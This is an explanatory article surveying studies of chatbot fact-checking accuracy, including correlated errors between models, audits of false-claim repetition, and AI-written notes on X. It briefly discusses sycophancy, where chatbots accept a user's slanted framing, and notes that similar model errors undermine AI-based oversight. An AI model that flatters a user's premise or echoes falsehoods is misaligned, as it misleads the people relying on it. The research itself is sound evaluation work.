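Caulfield's example is a social media post blaming the bowling company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. The model's first answer largely restated the post's argument. The follow-up question, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?", also brought out the company's case, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling can earn about $60,000, more than a league brings in over 36 weeks. When the evidence question was asked without first pasting in the post, the model lacked the context and gave an answer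 closer to advice on whether to go bowling there.

Caulfield reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the average answer in more than a thousand tests of AI Mode. In an earlier post quoted in kau.sh's *sorting prompt*, Caulfield says the second pass should happen "without putting a thumb on the scale". This fits the evidence on search terms and sycophancy, since a request for both sides broadens the search and doesn't tell the model which answer the user wants.

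The size of the benefit is uncertain. Caulfield graded the answers with an automatic rater he made himself, and the post gives no scores. Such a rater might score longer or more balanced answers higher even if they are no more accurate. Caulfield was also working with Google on teaching material for AI Mode at the time, which is a reason to want an independent test.

A second pass can correct an answer if the model missed a relevant page, misunderstood the question or accepted the user's framing without checking it. It can't correct a mistake that all the available pages share, and it may not correct a misconception the model learned in training, because the same model chooses and weighs the evidence both times. Many of the sources in the Bowlero answer were Reddit posts, and Caulfield advises tracing the $60,000 figure before sharing it. The user gains evidence if the second pass finds a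 new, separate source, but their confidence should hardly change if it returns the same pages in a tidier format.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different company's chatbot gives a much better second opinion. They used hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, taken from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

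| | Hugging Face leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase for models from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

Models of similar size, or built on the same base architecture, also shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. On HELM, when either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, the two models' agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher, over twice the effect of a shared company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Checking one leading chatbot's answer with another company's may therefore be a less independent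 check than users expect.

Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would tend to pick them too. The rate of agreement also depends on the subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

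These figures can't be converted directly into the 60% in the worked case, because when the only verdicts are "true" and "false", two checkers that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same claims. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, as a checker does when it compares a page with a claim. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

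The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so the worked case resembles the pair in the study whose errors were most alike. At the average correlation, two checkers that are each right 90% of the time would both be right about 19 times as often as they would both be wrong. Agreement from the second would therefore roughly double the odds that the first is right.

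Kohli also estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Two models are worth 1.4, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The study deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

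A vote among models did not reliably beat the best single model. On Kohli's three sets of sentences, the panel scored 0.2 points higher than its best member on one and 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on the others. On Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models gave the right answer. A user rarely knows which model will be best for a particular claim, so these comparisons somewhat understate the value of asking several.

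Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing a second model from another family helps. They trained simple classifiers to judge each claim from the internal activity of 15 downloadable models. Pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered too, so a different but less accurate model could easily be a worse second checker.

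When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, depending on the models and the test. To expose some of these errors without knowing the right answers, they suggest asking separately about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more must be wrong about one of them. In their tests, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't expose an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects its opposite.

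There is also good evidence that checking with a different model works better than asking the same one again. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the model's most common answer was right for 36.7%, while the answer favoured by a panel of four models was right for 56.7%. On graduate science questions, the gain was only 2.6 points and not statistically significant.

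Liu's explanation is that models agree when they solve a mathematics problem correctly but tend to give different answers when they get it wrong. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to those competition problems, but they did on 3.0% of the science questions and 14.3% of a set of general knowledge questions with up to ten options. This suggests that people checking facts would do slightly better to ask open questions. If two chatbots both name 1987 when asked for the year of an event, that is stronger evidence than if both answer "yes" when asked whether it happened in 1987, because mistaken models could have named many other years.

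### When models disagree

Models often disagree, so they don't all make the same mistakes. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave five models 1,000 claims that people had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform, and reported that the models disagreed on 67% of them. Jordanov is the chief executive of Lenz, and evidence that chatbots give conflicting verdicts helps the case for a separate fact-checking service. However, Lenz published the verdicts for every claim, so others can examine what the figure means.

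The five models had to answer with a single label: "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". Any difference counted as disagreement, even between "True" and "Mostly True". Willison gives an example in the comments on kostaj's *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News. Four models answered "False" to the claim that all almonds are grown in California and one answered "Misleading", although all five may have known the same facts about almonds.

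The test also counted Gemini 3 Pro as two of its five models, once with search and once without. Those two agreed on 75% of claims, more than any other pair. Only two of the five models could search the web, and none could explain its answer or abstain.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) repeated the test in the summer with newer models and different claims. All five models could search and wrote a few sentences of reasoning before giving a verdict, and the prompt defined each label.

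| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 997 |
| Labels to choose from | 4 | 5 |
| Any difference between models | 67% | 63% |
| Two or more labels apart | 34% | 23% |
| "True" from one model, "False" from another | 21% | 3% |

The overall rate barely changed, but outright contradictions became rare. Search and reasoning may have made the verdicts more accurate. The models may also have read the same pages, and so could share the same errors. The new scale allowed more intermediate verdicts, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Neither test had an answer key, so they show that some verdicts must be wrong or at least badly labelled, but not which ones or how often the unanimous verdicts were right.

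The models were more likely to disagree when at least one of them reported low confidence. In the second test, verdicts differed by two or more labels on 3% of the claims where every model rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10, and on 54% of those where at least one rated it 6 or lower. A single model's rating is less informative, since 76% of all the ratings were 9 or 10.

A clear contradiction between two chatbots is a good reason to open the sources. A difference between "mostly true" and "misleading" may only be a difference in labels, and the chatbots' explanations will usually show whether they disagree about the facts.

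### Turning to a search engine

The Copilot users who verified answers with a search engine often believed they were going back to the original source. One planned to look further "in the traditional way, Google", and another assumed that Copilot was summarising Google's top results. According to Seymour and colleagues, Copilot draws on Bing, so a Google search would have been a little more independent than the second participant thought, though the two search engines may return many of the same pages.

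The benefit of a second check depends on where the first answer went wrong. If the chatbot misread a good page or added something from memory, the user can find the mistake by reading the page, even if a second search returns the same results. If the chatbot repeated a misleading page, finding that page again will seem to confirm the error. To catch it, the user needs to search with different words or find a source that did its own reporting or research.

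The search engine's results may also begin with another AI answer, as Google's did for most searches phrased as questions in Xu and colleagues' data. Someone who goes from Copilot to Google and reads only the summary has consulted a second chatbot, which may make the same errors as the first.

Seymour and colleagues suggest adding a button that opens the user's prompt in a search engine, because people are more likely to check an answer if checking takes little effort. They acknowledge that the button would help only as far as the user can recognise a good source. The search would also repeat the wording of the original prompt, including any slant.

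### Judging the claim before seeing the AI's answer

A person's judgement can serve as a second check if they make it before seeing the AI's verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining people with AI. In the usual one, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision. In the other, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and an AI.

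The researchers simulated the alternative, rather than running it live, by pairing judgements that people had made without AI advice in earlier experiments. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. They covered skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, online reviews, predictions of rearrest, and news headlines from a 2024 experiment.

Separate judgements were more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from extra human work rather than from independence.

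Most of the difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently reached that answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct judgement 80% of the time, but the second person disagreed with the AI only 47% of the time. The claims the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too, so human errors are not fully independent of a model's errors either.

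Using separate judgements depends on having a reasonably accurate AI. This method did 10.4 points better than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong, and the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those differences stayed the same, the advantage would disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%, which could happen with claims that propagandists have surrounded with false pages. People also need some skill at the task. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time, some versions of AI advice with explanations beat separate judgements.

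Someone checking a claim alone can use part of the method by writing down a verdict before asking a chatbot, leaving that verdict out of the prompt, and consulting another person if the chatbot disagrees. That person should hear the claim before either verdict.

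## How often AI checks reach the right verdict

Researchers can test an AI check by giving a chatbot claims already known to be true or false and counting how many it judges correctly. The score reflects every step of the check, from searching to weighing the evidence, but a high score does not show that the check is independent of what the model already believed.

Suppose a chatbot only looks up each claim on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, and repeats the verdict it finds. If researchers use PolitiFact's verdicts as the answer key, the chatbot scores 100%. Its answer is good evidence for someone who hasn't read the PolitiFact article but adds nothing for someone who has. A second chatbot that assesses the evidence itself and is right only 75% of the time would be more useful to someone who has read the article. If its errors are unrelated to PolitiFact's, its verdict has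 a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3.

The score also depends on how many of the test claims somebody has already checked. If s is that share, then:

overall accuracy = s × (accuracy on checked claims) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on new claims)

For example, a chatbot might be right about 95% of claims that fact-checkers have already checked and 60% of new ones. It would score 91.5% on a test in which 90% of the claims had already been checked. If only 20% of the claims people bring to it had been checked, it would be right 67% of the time.

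### Matching PolitiFact's labels

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The researchers gave each model a claim and the name of whoever had made it, then asked it to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer "not enough information". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of the best chatbots of late 2026. The differences between test conditions are more likely to still hold.

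The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every label equal weight. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were right. Recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. The two combine into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 300 claims should be labeled "False", and a model gives that label to 200 claims, 120 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 for "False" is 0.48. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels.

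Macro F1 penalizes a model that overuses one common label. If 30% of claims were false, a model that always answered "False" would be 30% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.08 because it would score zero on the other five labels. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

Without search or other help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so the weakest did no better than guessing. The scores are low partly because the scale has six labels. A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" gets no credit, although a reader would learn much the same from either. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when it could choose only true or false.

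Reasoning models did little better. Web search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it. One of the two Gemini search models gave a link in 14 of its 6,137 answers and the other gave none, which suggests that they hardly used their search results.

The GPT models cited PolitiFact more than any other source. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44%. Much of their improvement therefore probably came from finding the published verdicts used to grade them.

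The cited sites were mostly reliable but leaned left. DeVerna and colleagues measured lean by who had shared a site on Twitter, from −1 for sites shared only by Democrats to +1 for sites shared only by Republicans. The most common value was about −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, and the lean remained after they removed PolitiFact from the data. Because the measure describes a site's audience rather than its content, an accurate site shared mostly by Democrats would also count as left-leaning. The researchers leave open whether the models, the search tools or the supply of accurate pages caused the pattern.

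### When the evidence includes the verdict

The highest scores came from giving the model summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, the system found the three, six or nine most similar summaries in a curated database of 24,451. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best set-up reached a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

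Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the system retrieved six summaries, they included the one about the claim itself 98% of the time, so the model only had to recognise that summary and copy its verdict. Even that was hard for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which gained 0.26, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4o mini.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish this because the summaries included verdicts, so a model could reach 0.90 without reasoning about the evidence. The result mainly measures how well models relay a human check. Keeping the evidence in the summaries but removing the verdicts would have been a better test.

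Relaying existing fact-checks is still useful, because many people would never look for one themselves, and a chatbot can bring them the result of hours of human work. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes people on X asking Grok whether wartime images from the Middle East were real. Grok missed some manipulated material, but it also gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers, including the Persian-language site Factnameh.

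AI tools sometimes fail to relay a fact-check that already exists. For Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025), researchers used Google Lens, an image search tool, to search for screenshots from misleading videos that Full Fact had already checked. The AI Overviews got at least ten of the clips wrong. Searching with an image may be less likely to turn up a written article about it than searching with the words of the claim.

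### False stories spread by three governments

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines on the same questions. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, along the lines of "did this happen?", and the other assumed that the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic monastery in Ukraine, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the second type of question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

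NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three displayed above their links. NPR then judged each AI answer on three points:

- whether it opened with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenged the false premise
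- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point
- whether it ended with the right conclusion

An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none as a complete failure, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise of the monastery question.

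Meta AI gave a muddled answer about a false claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph, so readers who stopped earlier would have seen the story attributed to a respectable magazine and missed the caveat.

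To compare AI with search engines, NPR counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. A page of links failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than pages of links, and AI summaries failed more often. The rules favored search engines, because a page could pass with one good link among several bad ones, and a user might not click the good one. The chatbots' lead over links is therefore fairly convincing, at least for this kind of story.

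The search summaries varied by company. Google's appeared for all but three questions and debunked most of the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half the questions and usually failed to debunk the story, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. Someone who reads the AI summary at the top of a results page may therefore get a much weaker check than someone who asks a chatbot.

Google objected to the method. Its spokesperson said that many of the responses counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. NPR's separate category for muddled answers partly addresses the objection about context. The objection about rarity is stronger, because the test covered 180 chatbot answers on state propaganda in English, and the error rate for everyday questions could be quite different.

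The test also included only false stories, so a chatbot that rejected every surprising claim would have scored 100%. Without true stories, the test doesn't give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the chatbots are to debunk a false story as a true one. If they wrongly debunk 5% of true stories, the ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.05 = 15, but if they wrongly debunk 25%, it is only 3.

### Fewer refusals and more false answers

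NewsGuard's own audits have the same limitation, but they go back further. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later, while the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard counts all remaining answers as debunking the claim, so that share rose from 51% to 65%.

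| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots debunked more falsehoods in 2025 than in 2024, a gain obscured by the headline about a doubled error rate. Axios also noted that web access and fewer refusals had made the chatbots more useful for some prompts. But the change was bad for users on balance, because the net additional answers were wrong more often than right. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 points and debunks by 14.

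NewsGuard blames the decline in accuracy on web search, which gave the chatbots current pages without a reliable way to tell a credible outlet from a site planted by propagandists. Perplexity, which is built around search, had the sharpest decline. It debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later, according to The Decoder. Claude and Gemini did best in 2025, with error rates of 10% and about 17%.

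These rates vary too much to support fine comparisons. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), false answers and refusals totaled 25%, down from 40% in June. August's figure was 35%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 newer chatbots, based on ten false claims. With so few claims, one or two difficult ones can noticeably change the average, and the claims change from audit to audit.

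### Outdated and inconsistent answers

Many checks concern ordinary facts, such as who is entitled to a benefit or what the voting rules are. Full Fact began testing these in 2026 by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on democratic questions.

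Full Fact's October report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mixed results. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. But chatbots sometimes gave old information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

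A cited page can fully support an outdated answer if the page itself is out of date. Two chatbots can easily share this error, since both may find the same old government page. The remedy is to check the page's date or ask the chatbot when the rule last changed.

In a handful of cases, chatbots gave clearly inconsistent answers from one day to the next. Most of the other tests asked each question only once, so they could miss this. A chatbot that answers a question correctly on six days out of seven would usually pass such a test but would still mislead a user who asked on the seventh day.

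The score also depends on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed when the study also counted bias and poor choice of sources. An answer can contain a small error and still reach the right verdict on the claim, so neither figure measures how often the verdicts were wrong.

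### Claims that nobody has checked yet

New claims are a harder test of verification because there is no fact-check to copy, the event happened after the model's training, and the earliest pages may all come from people spreading the claim. Chatbots did well on the same-day questions in the Stanford news audit, but the BBC had already reported the answers.

Reputable outlets can also be wrong in the first days of a story. In June 2025, a story spread that China had sent transport planes to Iran. According to NewsGuard, reputable outlets including *The Telegraph* carried it, so it filled the search results, and chatbots presented it as fact. The cargo airline Cargolux had posted a denial on its website, saying that its tracking data showed no flight entering Iranian airspace. To get this claim right, a chatbot had to give more weight to the airline, which could track the flights directly,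 than to newspapers repeating the story. Normally it is sensible to trust established newspapers over one company's notice.

Benchmarks rarely reproduce this situation because they use old claims. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much pages published after a claim help a model check it. They took real claims and web evidence from the AVeriTeC collection, removed evidence that came from fact-checking sites, and dated the remaining pages where they could. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small downloadable model, judged 2,513 claims as supported or refuted, once with only the pages published by the date of the claim and once with all of them.

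| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier pages only | Accuracy, all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one earlier page | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier page found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Later pages raised accuracy by about 6 points overall. For claims with some earlier evidence, the gain was 3.1 points. Lu and Setiawan treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because they also had to drop pages they couldn't date. For claims with no earlier page, where the model otherwise had only its memory to rely on, the gain was 9 points. These claims made up more than half the collection, though some probably had early evidence that the researchers failed to date.

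The model's training data can also include information from after a claim was made. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B was right about 75.3% of the claims, most of which date from before its training ended. In another test, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in claims with placeholders, and the share of true claims the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it had classified the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine as true with certainty, but it rejected the same sentence without the names.

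Nobody could verify a sentence with its names removed, so the drop doesn't prove much by itself. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-2 XL, which was trained on text collected before 2018 that could not have included the outcomes of most of the claims. It accepted more true claims after the names were removed. This supports the explanation that Qwen3-14B had memorized the outcomes, although the comparison is rough because GPT-2 XL is such a weak model.

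The effect of pages published after a claim depends on the collection. They made almost no difference on QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, because 91% of the evidence retrieved predated the claim. A proper test would need dated evidence for claims made after a model's training, and Lu and Setiawan know of no collection that has it.

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters put neutral questions about claims they were checking to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing their articles, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Five of those six had persisted from before publication. The sixth was a new error by Grok, which withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

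The fall from 33 to six is the clearest sign in any of these tests that chatbots do better once there is a human check for them to repeat. The comparison is rough because Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked, one entry can cover errors by several models, and other outlets may have published corrections in the meantime.

Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Several models accepted an AI-generated image of a broken window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok and ChatGPT said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the image files, and that Full Fact had used a developer connection rather than the ordinary ChatGPT. The objection is fair for the visual claims, since a model that can't open the picture has only the text around it, but such a model should abstain, and these models gave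 confident answers.

Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, by which time the website could presumably find Full Fact's articles. The result may mean that newer models are better, that they relay published checks well, or both. To find out whether the current Gemini would have caught the errors unaided, someone would have had to ask it before the articles were published.

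### AI-written notes on X

Most of these tests score AI tools against human fact-checkers' verdicts, so a tool can match the fact-checkers but never beat them. An experiment on X avoided this limit by having other people judge both. X's Community Notes lets users attach short notes with sources to misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

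Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note-writer on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026. It took posts that users had flagged, searched the web and X with a Grok model, and passed the results to GPT-5 mini, which decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. GPT-5 mini wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for another 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient.

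The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 users, who knew which notes came from an AI. X infers each rater's political leaning from past ratings. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model, which counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes |
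|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 |

AI notes did better in all three groups, but only slightly among right-leaning raters. In the researchers' more detailed equation, the advantage shrinks as raters become more partisan and disappears about 0.55 to the right of centre, on a scale where "right-leaning" begins at 0.15. The claim that AI notes appeal across the political spectrum is therefore better supported for moderates on both sides than for strongly right-leaning users.

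A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human ones). Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. The AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which X's formula penalises. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, 0.21 compared with 0.18. People who rated an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal marks 71% of the time, and preferred the AI's in 54% of the remaining cases.

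The AI notes' advantage in helpfulness came from better sources and more neutral language, not from greater accuracy. Raters could tag a note they found less than fully helpful as incorrect, and they did so about equally often for AI notes (24.0%) and human ones (22.6%), with no statistically significant difference. Raters more often said that an AI note was not needed, typically because it had corrected a joke or an opinion, and a count of right verdicts would miss this fault.

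The AI did not read existing Community Notes, so it was not simply rewording them. Its searches could still find published fact-checks, and 3.9% of its notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 0.7% of human notes. The human notes were not fully independent of AI either, since 2.6% cited Grok. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage. Li and Bakker explain that spotting such content often takes specialised tools their system lacked, such as reverse image search.

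## What people believe after checking with AI

An accurate verdict helps only if it makes the reader's beliefs more accurate. Neither the ratings of notes on X nor the narrow-search experiments measured whether this happened.

Studies usually measure discernment, the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones has a discernment of 20 points. If a check raises those figures to 70% and 50%, the person has become more trusting but no better at telling true from false.

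### An early experiment with ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) recruited a representative sample of 2,159 people in the United States. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

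In both sets, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw fact-checks written by people, a third saw checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and a fourth could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's check. ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines but rarely confirmed true ones.

| ChatGPT's judgement | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

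Human fact-checks raised belief discernment by 18.1 points over the control group. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and by 0.3 points when people could choose whether to see them, but neither change was statistically significant. Human checks also raised sharing discernment by 9.0 points, while ChatGPT's barely changed it.

Human checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly changed belief in false ones, so most of their gain came from confirming true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to produce the same gain. Berger and colleagues reused these data and, like the original researchers, counted "unsure" as wrong, which put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%.

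Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1. DeVerna and colleagues count both changes as harm, but the second may have been reasonable. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones, so an "unsure" verdict was 6.5 times as likely for a true headline as for a false one. A reader who knew those rates and thought a headline was 50% likely to be true should have raised that to 87% after seeing "unsure". The participants probably didn't know the rates, and 40 headlines give only a rough estimate of them, but how a reader should interpret "unsure" depends on how often that checker uses it for true and false headlines.

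People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's checks opened an average of 21.6 when judging belief. About half of all those given the choice opened nearly every check, while the rest opened only a handful. Belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false was 29 points higher among those who opened the check than among those who didn't. The checks may not have caused this difference, since people may have opened them for headlines they already found plausible, or those who opened the most checks may have been more trusting in general.

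### Asking Grok and Perplexity

ChatGPT 3.5 answered from memory about headlines a researcher chose, whereas people on X choose what to check. *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X, mostly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

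Democrats and Republicans both asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as earlier research found for professional fact-checkers and crowds. So Republicans who preferred Grok were not using a tool that simply favored their party.

The researchers compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. That 64.0% is the fairest standard, since a chatbot can hardly match experts consistently when they disagree among themselves. The versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, at a rate not significantly below 64.0%.

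The figures seem to have changed in a later version of the study. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite it as counting 1,555,275 requests instead of 1,671,841. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap looks small, though these rates may also mean that the posts were hard to classify.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. One rated the post true and the other rated it false in 13.6% of cases, so people who relied on different chatbots could form opposite beliefs about the same post.

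In a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States, the researchers showed people AI fact-checks. The checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. This is a much better result than ChatGPT 3.5's, perhaps partly because the verdicts were more decisive. But when participants knew a check came from Grok, their responses divided along party lines. Naming Perplexity did not have this effect. People were partly judging the checker's reputation, which can be sensible if the reputation reflects accuracy, but party loyalty is a poor guide to accuracy.

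### When the post is true

Tests that use only false stories miss much of what people ask about. Wack and Warren collected a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 by searching for phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 original posts and judged 51.4% of them true. The search would miss requests worded differently. About a quarter of the requests seemed rhetorical, but excluding them changed the share judged true by less than two percentage points.

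Grok's verdicts don't establish whether the posts were true. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of the posts, and among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Even where the two chatbots agree, they may be making the same errors. Still, Grok's verdicts were evenly split between "true" and "false", which shows that it wasn't giving everyone the same answer.

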